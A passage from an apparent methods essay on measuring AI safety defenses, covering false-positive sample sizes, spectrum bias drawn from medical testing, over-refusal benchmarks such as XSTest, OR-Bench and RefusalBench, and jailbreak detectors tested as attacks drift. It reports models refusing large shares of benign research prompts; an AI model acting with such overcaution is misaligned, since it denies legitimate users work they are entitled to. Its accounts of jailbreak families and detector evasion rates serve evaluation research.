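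The raw flag rate isn't a safe substitute. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates rare outcomes and understates common ones. By its formula, a defense with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags more requests than are harmful whenever the prevalence is below one in six. A very low flag rate can also understate how many requests are harmful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognized only about a fifth of the defect patterns in a system that handles transactions. It concludes that a reported defect rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some cases independently. The random samples of unflagged traffic described earlier would provide that check.

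### How many benign requests a test needs

When positives are rare, a small false-positive rate greatly reduces precision, but a small sample can't measure that rate accurately. Lyu, Fujitani and Harada (2023), in *Seropositivity for SARS-CoV-2 in a General Population*, criticize an antibody survey for assuming that its test never gave false positives. The test had given none among 163 people without the infection, but a test with a false-positive rate of 1.8% would do the same 5% of the time. A rate that low still matters because the estimated share of people surveyed who had antibodies was only 3.4%.

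To calculate the sample a defense needs, suppose its true false-positive rate is *f*. The chance that it flags none of *n* independent benign requests is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, an evaluator needs enough requests to make this chance less than 5% at a rate of 0.05%:

(1 − 0.0005)^*n* < 0.05

This requires 5,990 requests with no false alarms. For other small rates, *n* is roughly 3/*f*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 requests, and below 0.01% about 30,000. The 210 benign requests used to test CTO could at best have shown a rate below about 1.4%.

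An evaluator should plan to test more than the minimum number of requests, because even a good defense may raise a false alarm. A defense with a true false-alarm rate of 0.01% has only a 55% chance of getting through 5,990 requests without one. With one false alarm, the evaluator needs about 9,500 requests in total to show that the rate is below 0.05%, and with two, about 12,600.

The requests also need to be independent and benign. Six thousand variations on 60 templates provide much less evidence than 6,000 requests from different people. If the evaluator draws the requests from traffic in which one in 1,000 is harmful, about six will be harmful, and correct flags on those would be counted as false alarms. To correct this, experts need to review only the flagged requests, because a few harmful ones left among thousands of unflagged requests barely change the denominator of the false alarm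 rate.

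## Which requests are in the test set

An evaluator can collect many benign requests and still get a misleading false-positive rate, because some, like the cake recipes in the earlier example, are much easier to recognize than others. Harmful requests vary in the same way. Medical researchers call this mix of easy and hard cases the spectrum, and have known since the 1970s that the wrong mix can make a poor test look excellent.

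### Severe cases and healthy controls

Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett write in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that "almost any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected". Their example is CEA, a substance in the blood that seemed likely to reveal bowel cancer. An early study found high levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer, and much lower levels in healthy people and people with various other conditions. When later studies included people with less advanced cancer and people with other cancers or digestive disorders, the test's accuracy "plummeted", and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis.

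In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) investigated why so many promising tests had turned out to be worthless, and CEA was also one of their two examples. They concluded that a study needs a broad spectrum of patients both with and without the disease. Sensitivity looks too high if the patients with the disease are all severe cases, and specificity looks too high if those without the disease are all healthy. This problem is now called spectrum bias.

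Researchers have estimated its size by comparing different studies of the same test. They use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a person with the disease tests positive divided by the odds that a person without it does. With 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, those odds are 4 and 1/4, so the ratio is 16. Across 218 evaluations of medical tests, studies that compared sick patients with a separate control group had ratios 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of ordinary clinical patients. Tripling the ratio from 16 to 48 is enough to raise measured sensitivity and specificity from 80% to 87% each.

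A later analysis of 487 studies found ratios 4.9 times as high in those that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies had that design, though, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The inflation was large for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

Sometimes there is hardly any inflation. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reviewed nine studies, four of which used controls not suspected of having the disease. Without those four, the pooled sensitivity was 80% and the specificity 99%, much the same as before. Five studies can't rule out a moderate effect, but the result is plausible because these assays detect the tuberculosis bacterium's DNA, which people with other back problems don't have. Safety classifiers are probably more like CEA, since they have to rely on words and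 topics that harmful and benign requests share.

This bias can also make a test look worse. In the analysis of 487 studies, odds ratios were about half as high when researchers chose patients whom doctors had already referred for the test. Doctors may have settled the obvious cases earlier, leaving the doubtful ones. The same applies to the second stage of Anthropic's classifier system, which receives only the 5.5% of traffic that the first stage flags as suspicious. It would probably score worse on those requests than on all traffic.

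### Error rates that move with prevalence

The earlier calculations of precision kept sensitivity and the false-positive rate fixed while prevalence changed. In medicine, sensitivity and the false-positive rate often change with prevalence. Researchers examined 23 groups of studies, each covering one test, and found a statistically significant link between prevalence and accuracy in eight. In the studies of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

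A larger analysis of 6,909 studies found the same pattern on average. By its estimates, a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the quarter with the highest.

This probably happens because the kinds of people with and without the disease change along with prevalence, not because of prevalence alone. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a cut-off on a continuous trait, as with blood sugar and diabetes. When the population's average rises, more people cross the cut-off. People who already had the disease move further above it and become easier to detect, while more healthy people come close to it and become easier to flag by mistake.

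The same thing could happen when a developer moves a defense from one product to another. For the earlier defense with a 0.1% false-positive rate, precision rose from 49% to 91% when harmful requests went from one in 1,000 to one in 100. But if the second product is a tool for security researchers, whose benign requests look more like attacks, the false-positive rate might rise to 1%. Precision would then stay at 49% despite the tenfold rise in prevalence.

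According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, some researchers call test accuracy unpredictable because it depends so much on circumstances. One proposal is to report the probability of disease after a test result instead. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because that probability depends on prevalence as well as on the spectrum. Reporting accuracy separately for the groups of patients in whom it differs, which the paper also mentions as a recommendation, is more practical.

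### Easy and hard requests

Blunt harmful requests, such as a plain demand for bomb-making instructions, are like severe cases of a disease, and disguised or ambiguous requests are like early cases. Sensitivity measured on blunt requests shows little about sensitivity to the disguised or ambiguous ones. Even an average over many kinds of attack depends on how many of each kind the evaluator included.

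MTK, one of the jailbreak detectors described earlier, caught 0.2% of one family of attacks on Llama-3 and an average of 78.5% of the other eleven families. Weighting all twelve families equally gives a sensitivity of 72%. If half of all real attacks came from the family it almost always missed, its sensitivity would be 39%. Attackers have good reason to favor the family that works, so equal weighting probably overstates MTK's sensitivity to real attacks.

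The medical comparison is imperfect. An early cancer is less dangerous for the moment than an advanced one, but a disguised request can be just as dangerous as a blunt one, and the person who disguised it may be more determined. Severity ratings like those in the MedHarm benchmark grade how much harm a request could do. They therefore don't describe the spectrum that matters for sensitivity, because the evaluator also needs to know how hard each request is to recognize.

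On the benign side, a random sample of chat is the healthy control group. The patients with a similar-looking disease are people with legitimate questions about medicine, security or chemistry. To see how the two groups combine, let *b* be the share of benign requests that lie near the boundary, *f*₁ the false-positive rate on those, and *f*₂ the rate on all the others. Then

overall false-positive rate = *b*·*f*₁ + (1 − *b*)·*f*₂

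Suppose 2% of benign requests lie near the boundary and the defense flags 30% of them, but only 0.02% of the rest. In a million benign requests:

| Benign requests | Number | Share flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| All others | 980,000 | 0.02% | 196 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.62% | 6,196 |

About 97% of the false alarms fall on 2% of the requests. The overall rate of 0.62% is the right figure for estimating how many false alarms the product will raise, but a toxicologist deciding whether to subscribe needs the 30% rate for that 2%. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 50, so an evaluation should report both.

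Neither rate can be calculated from the other without knowing *b*, which varies between products. If only 0.2% of benign requests lay near the boundary, the same defense would have an overall rate of 0.08%. That is nearly eight times lower, even though the defense would handle each request in the same way.

Anthropic's newer classifiers have a flag rate of only 0.05%. They would have the same rate if they flagged half the requests from a profession that sends one request in 1,000 and flagged nobody else. There is no evidence that this happened.

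Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such groups. In the example, a random sample of 5,000 benign requests would include about 100 near the boundary. If the defense flagged 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for that group would be roughly 22% to 40%. An evaluator could narrow this to about 27% to 33% by collecting 1,000 such requests. The random sample would still be useful for estimating *b*, and the evaluator could then use the formula to combine the two estimates.

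The evaluator has to define "near the boundary" before seeing which requests the defense flags. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to put every false alarm in the difficult group, which would make the defense look worse than it is on difficult requests and perfect on easy ones. A definition based on subject and user, such as "questions about toxic doses from people who treat poisoning", avoids this.

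### Three sets of benign prompts

Researchers have built several sets of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. The prompts in three of the best-known sets were chosen in quite different ways, which affects what the refusal rates on each set mean.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways in which a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with a harmless second meaning, such as "coke" for the drink. Others ask how to steal a car in a video game, what armed robbery is, or what a fictional spy's password might be. *XSTest* also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made with small edits to the safe questions. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

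Röttger and colleagues chose the questions for their wording, not for having fooled a model, so a good model can refuse almost none of them. The set can show whether a model reacts to alarming words and which kinds of wording trigger refusals. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

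These totals depend on giving each of the ten types equal weight. GPT-4 refused 16 questions (6.4%), and 13 of them asked for private details of fictional characters. Without that type, it would have refused 3 of 225, or 1.3%. Users presumably don't devote a tenth of their questions to that type, so neither percentage estimates a false-positive rate in practice. The results for single types are also imprecise. If a model refused none of the 25 questions of one type, its true refusal rate for that type could still be as high as 11%.

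XSTest's safe questions are all clearly safe, so they can't show how a model treats a virologist with a dual-use question. Their unsafe counterparts are mostly blunt, and GPT-4 refused all but one. Röttger and colleagues included them because they catch a model that answers everything, but say that they aren't a comprehensive test of safety. In medical terms, the set resembles a diagnostic study that compares severe cases with controls who have a superficially similar symptom.

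Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) wanted many more prompts for *OR-Bench*, but found that random samples of ordinary prompts produced very few refusals. They had Mixtral, an AI model with few safety restrictions, write up to 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five prompts that were supposed to be safe but likely to be refused. Three other AI models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. About 80,000 passed, and Cui and colleagues added 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything.

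Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the 80,000 prompts, and an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 49%. Mixtral was told to write prompts that models would wrongly reject, so these rates reflect how well it did so as much as how the models respond to users. The set is large enough for detailed comparisons between models and between subjects, but it provides less evidence than 80,000 independent requests would, because one model wrote all the prompts from at most 20,000 starting points.

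OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models from different developers. Choosing prompts by whether models refuse them has two drawbacks.

Selecting refused prompts for the hard subset concentrates labeling mistakes, because models are more likely to refuse prompts that really are harmful. When Cui and colleagues checked the three-model vote, it had accepted 16% of harmful prompts as safe. They calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be too, and they say that the real share was lower. That error is small for the full set of 80,000, but it would amount to 1,440 prompts, more than the entire hard subset of 1,000. Even if only 0.5% of the full set were harmful, and three-quarters of those prompts met the test for the hard subset, they would make up 300 of its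 1,000 prompts. A correct refusal of any of them would count as over-refusal. Experts therefore need to check a hard subset separately, even if the labels in the full set are good enough.

The other drawback is that the choice of models affects the ranking. If one model's refusals help determine which prompts are included, that model starts at a disadvantage against a model with just as many false positives on different prompts. Reassuringly, most model families kept the same internal order in the hard subset as in the full set. But the largest Llama 2 model refused slightly less than the smaller ones on the full set and more on the hard subset. Cui and colleagues suggest that the way they built the subset may explain this.

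Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) went further in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, building the prompts in OVERBENCH around each model's own errors. For each of 25 models, they trained a small classifier to predict which prompts the model would refuse. They then measured how much each word contributed to the prediction and gave the most influential words to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote new, harmless prompts containing them. If the classifier predicted a refusal, they added the new prompt to the set and could use it as a starting point for others. The full set contains 450,000 prompts across all the models.

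This is a good way of finding weaknesses. It showed, for example, that the word "sneak" often triggered refusals in both Qwen and Gemma models. A developer could use a list of such words to decide what to fix. But the refusal rate on prompts made to cause refusals has no simple relation to the rate in ordinary use.

Comparisons between models are also difficult. Eight of the 25 models belong to the Qwen family, and Pu and colleagues found that related models tend to react to similar words. If each model supplied a similar number of prompts, a Qwen model would be tested on many prompts designed for its close relatives. This can't explain the whole ranking, since the four Gemma models had the highest refusal rates. OVERBENCH also has no harmful prompts for comparison.

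None of the three sets contains real questions from working nurses, chemists or security staff. Prompts written to a recipe can reproduce the alarming vocabulary of such questions, but they may miss the long context, attached files and professional shorthand that make real ones easier or harder to classify. The jailbreak thresholds set on curated prompts failed on real users' prompts, which is a reason not to rely on invented prompts alone.

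### Attacks that change over time

The spectrum can also shift after an evaluation ends. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) includes 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 benign prompts from WildChat, dated between February and December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online platforms such as Reddit and Discord, and the researchers checked those by hand.

The other 3,000 were simulated. A website called JailbreakChat had let visitors vote on jailbreak templates, and archived copies showed how the votes changed. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates, favoring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. They attached a different harmful request to each.

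A detector was trained on the first month of data and tested on the rest. One version stayed fixed, while another was retrained every week on all the prompts so far, using its own verdicts as labels. The table shows sensitivity with the false-positive rate held at 1% or 0.1%.

| Detector | Whole period, 1% | Whole period, 0.1% | Last month, 1% | Last month, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
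| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% in the last month. Testing only at the start would have underestimated the later miss rate by a factor of more than 20. Weekly retraining prevented nearly all of the increase, and retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on human labels.

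Self-labeling worked less well when the detector started with only one week of human-labeled data. At a 1% false-positive rate, its sensitivity was 97.5% when the researchers retrained it weekly on its own verdicts, 98.0% when they didn't retrain it, and 99.8% when they retrained it on human labels. The retraining itself therefore wasn't the problem, but a detector retrained on its own verdicts can learn its own mistakes.

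These results probably understate how much attacks drift. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 76 templates, so the detector was often tested on a familiar template with a new request. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The regularly retrained detector's 99.7% sensitivity was measured on handwritten attacks that changed slowly. It caught only 12% of GCG attacks and 9% of AutoDAN attacks, which are generated automatically and weren't in the data.

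Their other method did better on these new attacks. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, swaps in ten different harmful requests, and checks whether the rest of the prompt still gets a model to comply. This caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN ones. But it did worse than the retrained detector on the ordinary jailbreaks, so an evaluator who tested only those would have no reason to use it.

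Benign requests can also drift as people find new uses for chatbots. Holding the false-positive rate at 0.1% makes the detectors comparable, but a deployed detector keeps its threshold until someone changes it, so its false-positive rate may rise. The 0.1% rate is also imprecise, because it corresponds to only about 20 of the benign prompts. A developer would do better to repeat both measurements regularly and date the results.

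### Test prompts in the training data

A benchmark can become easier even if users' requests stay the same. Cui and colleagues report that by 2024, Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's 250 safe questions. The model may have become better at recognizing safe requests in general, or its training data may have included the questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

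Meta's researchers removed Llama 2's recommended system prompt, partly in response to a preliminary version of Röttger and colleagues' results, and full refusals on XSTest fell from 38% to 14%. The prompt had applied to every conversation, so removing it probably helped people asking other questions too. Training the model on the 250 questions could have produced the same fall without helping anyone who asked a different one.

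Contamination can lower a model's measured refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 10% of new prompts like those in XSTest. If 150 of the 250 test prompts were in its training data and it has learned to answer all of those, it will refuse about 10 of the remaining 100, for a measured rate of 4%. An evaluator could detect this by writing another 250 prompts in the same way and finding that the model refuses 10% of them. With sets this small, though, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point gap would run from about 2 to 10 points.

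Pu and colleagues give contamination as one of the main reasons for generating new prompts, but they don't measure how much it has affected the older sets. OVERBENCH is public, so its 450,000 prompts can end up in training data too. Rerunning the procedure for each new model protects against this, but it also makes progress hard to measure, because each run targets whatever weaknesses remain. A new version may refuse as many of its own custom-made prompts as the old version did, and still refuse far fewer requests from users.

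A developer can avoid this by keeping a fixed set private for comparing versions and using new prompts to look for new weaknesses. Harmful requests need the same care. A random split of the JailbreaksOverTime data would put the same 76 templates in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by date, as Piet and colleagues did, is more realistic, but popular templates still appear in both sets. To measure how a detector handles attacks it has never seen, an evaluator has to keep every prompt built from the test templates out of the training set.

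## Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal fairly, an evaluator needs to compare benign requests with harmful ones that are otherwise alike.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with protein-design tasks. It has 47 sets of three prompts, and each set applies the same kind of task to different proteins. In one set, the task is to design a small protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign tier, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline tier, and a toxin from *Staphylococcus* in the dual-use tier. The benchmark assigns proteins to tiers based on public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins.

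In May 2026, the researchers reported sending all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Each model had a short standing instruction to be a helpful research assistant. Three AI judges classified nearly all the answers, and the researchers used the majority label. One model, added later, had two judges. A separate set of 15 prompts, which any cautious model should refuse, ask for practical help in making something more harmful and mention no medical or defensive purpose.

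Refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows seven of the models, with Youden's J calculated as the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate.

| Model | All prompts | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.667 |
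| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0.379 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi refused the most prompts and looks safest by refusal rate, but it treated benign and dual-use prompts almost alike. Grok ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J.

Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter than Opus 4.6 and scored worse. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompt changed in the other direction. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration and not a safety improvement. The burden on researchers is clear, but the benchmark couldn't have detected much of a safety gain, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and every prompt in the should-refuse set. If Opus 4.7 also caught disguised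 requests that Opus 4.6 missed, these plain prompts wouldn't show it.

Refusal rates on benign prompts also depend on the mix of tasks. Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing enzymes. A laboratory that only predicts structures would therefore see a much lower refusal rate than the average.

### Whether refusing a dual-use request is correct

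The J in the table counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, which is questionable because those prompts keep a legitimate research context. For example, a protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be the basis of an antidote.

Weidener and colleagues therefore report a second version of J, which uses the 15 should-refuse prompts as the harmful ones. Both versions count false positives only on the benign tier. A reader who thinks all 141 research prompts deserve an answer can count any refusal of them as a false positive. The last column of this table does this by subtracting each model's overall refusal rate from its refusal rate on the should-refuse prompts.

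| Model | Should-refuse prompts refused | J, dual-use as harmful | J, should-refuse as harmful | J, all 141 as benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 | 0.537 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 | −0.100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 | 0.882 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 89.3% | 0.064 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
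| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.054 |

Grok ranks first in both published versions but would rank fifth of the 19 models in the last column, where Gemini leads. Gemini answers most dual-use research questions and refuses nearly all the plainly dangerous ones. Whether that is good or alarming depends on whether one thinks the dual-use questions should be answered. Opus 4.7 does worse than Opus 4.6 in all three versions, however the dual-use prompts are classified.

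GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of the dual-use prompts but, strangely, only 11% of the more dangerous should-refuse prompts. Part of this gap may come from how refusals were measured. AI judges read the answers to the dual-use prompts, while a program searched the answers to the should-refuse prompts for typical refusal phrases. More than a third of GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use refusals were indirect, meaning that it steered away from the task without saying no, and a phrase search can easily miss such refusals. In a comparison on 150 cases, the two methods disagreed on only four, but in all four the search had missed a hedged refusal.

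The online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, ranks models by J against the should-refuse prompts. It labels this version of J the paper's headline metric, although the paper's main analyses use the dual-use version. The leaderboard also includes Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts and had a J of 0.43. That would be a partial recovery from Opus 4.7, but the comparison isn't exact because two of the three judges had changed by then.

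Weidener and colleagues all work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, which builds on models like these and so has an interest in fewer refusals. That interest is more likely to affect which requests they classed as legitimate than how they counted refusals, since they published the main prompts, the judges' labels and their code, and anyone can redo the count. They withheld the text of the should-refuse prompts for safety reasons. This is sensible, but most readers can't check whether every one of those prompts deserves a refusal.

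### Five answers to the same prompt

Seven models each refused the should-refuse prompts in all 75 trials. Weidener and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 95.1% to 100% for each model's refusal rate, which treats the trials as independent. But the trials came from 15 prompts sent five times each. If a model always responds to the same prompt in the same way, the repeats add no information about other prompts. With 15 independent prompts and no failures, a failure rate of up to about 18% remains possible.

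Statisticians call trials that come in groups like this clustered, and they estimate how many independent observations the trials are worth:

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*]

Here *n* is the number of trials, *m* is the number of trials per prompt, and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt.

| Correlation between repeats | Effective sample size | Highest plausible failure rate |
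|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 15 | 18.1% |

For some of the models, *r* seems to be close to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different results in only 6 of 703 matched trials. If their answers to the same prompt had varied much from one trial to the next, the two models would have disagreed more often. The 235 benign trials for Opus 4.6 are therefore worth little more than 47 observations, one for each benign prompt. The paper's interval for the model's benign refusal rate is 28% to 40%, but about 22% to 48% would be more realistic. Even this may be too narrow, because prompts built from shared templates aren't fully independent.

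The decline from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is better supported because it shows up when we count prompts. All 21 benign prompts changed in the same direction, which would happen only about once in a million times if each change were equally likely to go either way.

The evidence from a smaller experiment in the same paper is weaker. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a credentialed scientist doing approved work, its refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. It would be surprising if vouching for a user made a model refuse more often. The paper says the confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals in its table, 30.1% to 54.3% and 49.0% to 72.9%, do overlap. They also treat the 60 trials in each condition as independent, though those trials use only 12 prompts. The whole difference is 12 trials, which two or three prompts could account for.

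In the same experiment, however, a standing instruction to refuse whenever in doubt raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7% on 36 prompts from all three tiers.

Answers can also cluster by model. After adjusting for task and risk tier, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% confidence interval was 15 to 30 when they grouped answers by prompt, and 6 to 78 when they grouped them by model. The wider interval better suits a claim about companies, because only four of the models came from Anthropic and those four may share a filter.

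The paper claims more for the filter explanation than its evidence supports. It treats the fact that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals have the same recorded reason, "safety policy", as a sign of standard refusal templates. But the researchers automatically assigned that reason to answers that a provider's filter had blocked, so their coding rule explains part of the uniformity.

An evaluator could instead use the 75 trials to send 75 different prompts once each. If the prompts were independent and none failed, the evaluator could put the failure rate below about 4%. Repeating prompts is useful for checking whether a defense is consistent, but it is a poor substitute for writing more prompts.

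### Answers between refusal and compliance

The judges in RefusalBench used five labels. *Compliance* means the model did the task, and *partial compliance* means it left out something substantial and added caveats. *Indirect refusal* means the model changed the subject or answered a narrower question, and *direct refusal* means it declined. *Non-responsive* covers answers that were off-topic, cut off or empty for reasons unrelated to safety.

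Weidener and colleagues use these labels to define "strict refusal" in three ways. In their methods section, it means direct refusals and non-responsive answers. In the results for individual models, it means direct and indirect refusals. In the main results, according to an appendix, it includes all three labels. For GPT-5.4 Mini, these definitions give dual-use refusal rates of 31.0%, 42.1% and 45.9%.

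The choice affects one of the paper's more striking claims, that DeepSeek R1 follows a different logic from Claude and refuses mainly benign requests to write bioinformatics scripts. In the results by model, DeepSeek R1 refused 0.4% of benign prompts, or one of 235 trials. The appendix gives 11.9%, or 28 trials, apparently because it includes non-responsive answers. One refusal can't support the claim, so it probably rests on answers that were cut off or off-topic. DeepSeek R1 may simply have had trouble finishing long scripts.

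Partial and indirect answers are the equivalent of the indeterminate results that STARD asks about, such as an unclear reading from a damaged blood sample. The two-by-two table has no place for them, so a study can add a third row. This version pools the answers of 18 models in RefusalBench, leaving out Nemotron, and treats the dual-use prompts as harmful:

| Answer | Dual-use prompts | Benign prompts |
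|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal or non-responsive | 41.8% | 20.0% |
| Partial compliance or indirect refusal | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Full compliance | 44.7% | 62.0% |

For benign prompts, the figure in the middle row is nearly as high as the one in the top row, so an evaluation that counted only outright refusals would miss almost half the cases in which a benign request got less than a full answer.

A study that has to end up with two categories must put the middle row somewhere, and its choice changes both error rates:

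| What happens to the middle row | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as refusal | 55.3% | 38.0% | 0.17 |
| Counts as compliance | 41.8% | 20.0% | 0.22 |
| Left out as missing | 48.3% | 24.4% | 0.24 |
| Always counts as an error | 41.8% | 38.0% | 0.04 |
| Always counts as a success | 55.3% | 20.0% | 0.35 |

Leaving out the unclear answers gives a better J than counting them all as refusals or all as compliance. This is a reason to distrust evaluations that drop such answers without saying so. Some medical researchers prefer to count every indeterminate result as an error. That is harsh, but reasonable here if a half-answer gives an attacker what they need and doesn't give a legitimate user enough help. If the model withholds only the dangerous details, the half-answer may be the best response to both people, and the last row is closer to the truth.

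These figures are averages over many models, and the effect on a single model can be much larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly complied with 64% of the dual-use prompts. Its sensitivity is 17% if those answers count as compliance and 81% if they count as refusals.

Someone would have to read the answers to choose between these figures. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least a tenth of them. They note that a partial answer might be a complete protocol with a disclaimer or a harmless redirection, and they leave that analysis for a later version. The judges recorded a safety-related reason for only 32% of the 540 partial answers from these nine models. A model can also leave something out because it lacks information or the ability to do the task, and such omissions shouldn't count in a defense's favor.

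Judges can also disagree about the middle categories. In 257 of 12,684 answers, all three judges chose different labels, and the most restrictive label won. Weidener and colleagues say this didn't affect their overall refusal rates, because 256 of the 257 answers received one of the three most restrictive labels. But any three different labels on a five-step scale must include one of those three, so the tie-breaking rule would have produced that result anyway. If the judges chose compliance, partial compliance and indirect refusal, the rule would make the final label an indirect refusal even though two judges thought the model had at least partly helped. Only 2% of answers were affected, so the overall results would change little.

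### Grading the content of an answer

OpenAI's safe-completion approach avoids some of these problems by checking whether the answer contains disallowed content, whether or not the model refused. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this as its main measure for harmful requests. A partial answer passes if it leaves out the dangerous part, while a working recipe for something dangerous fails even if a disclaimer precedes it.

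This is a better test of harm than counting refusals, but a model that refuses everything would still score 100%. A model that lacks the knowledge to help would also score well, even with no defense. The evaluator therefore has to grade helpfulness too, especially on benign requests, where a safe but useless answer is an error.

In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to measure both in health care. They used an automated process with human checks to produce 31,920 prompts that vary in how ambiguous the user's intent is. The prompts cover seven categories, including self-harm and medical misinformation. Of the 30 models tested, the most safety-focused often refused up to 80% of the hard benign prompts, while those specialized for medicine were often more useful but less safe. Larger models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4 tended to refuse more than some smaller ones.

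The 80% is an upper figure for the hardest prompts, so it doesn't describe how often people asking health questions get refused. The benchmark labels its prompts benign, but it is also meant to test dual-use and borderline questions, for which the ideal answer gives general guidance and stops before anything that could cause harm. For a question about medication and overdose, a good answer might explain the warning signs and leave out the lethal dose. Counting every omission as over-refusal would penalize that answer, but accepting every cautious answer as a safe completion would overlook the failure to help a nurse who needed the dose. Each prompt therefore needs a description of what a good answer includes and leaves out.

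### Benign requests in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The cards often mention over-refusal, but what the companies measure can differ a lot from what users experience.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, reports that Astra gives safer answers to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and more help with legitimate ones. It also reports fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats, which is a useful measure because refusal rates don't capture lectures attached to full answers. A chart compares safety with helpfulness, but the accompanying text doesn't give the number or source of the benign requests.

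The challenging requests in the same part of the card are based on real conversations in which OpenAI's existing models gave less than ideal responses. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. As with OR-Bench's hard subset, choosing prompts this way also favors a new model over the models whose mistakes were used to choose them.

OpenAI ran these tests without its system-level safeguards. This is the right way to measure the model's own behavior, but it can't measure how often the finished product interrupts legitimate users, because a separate classifier might block a request that the model would have answered well.

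In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Yet Fable 5 launched with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. The low rate was measured on other subjects, so both statements can be true, but a biologist who read only the first would have been badly misled.

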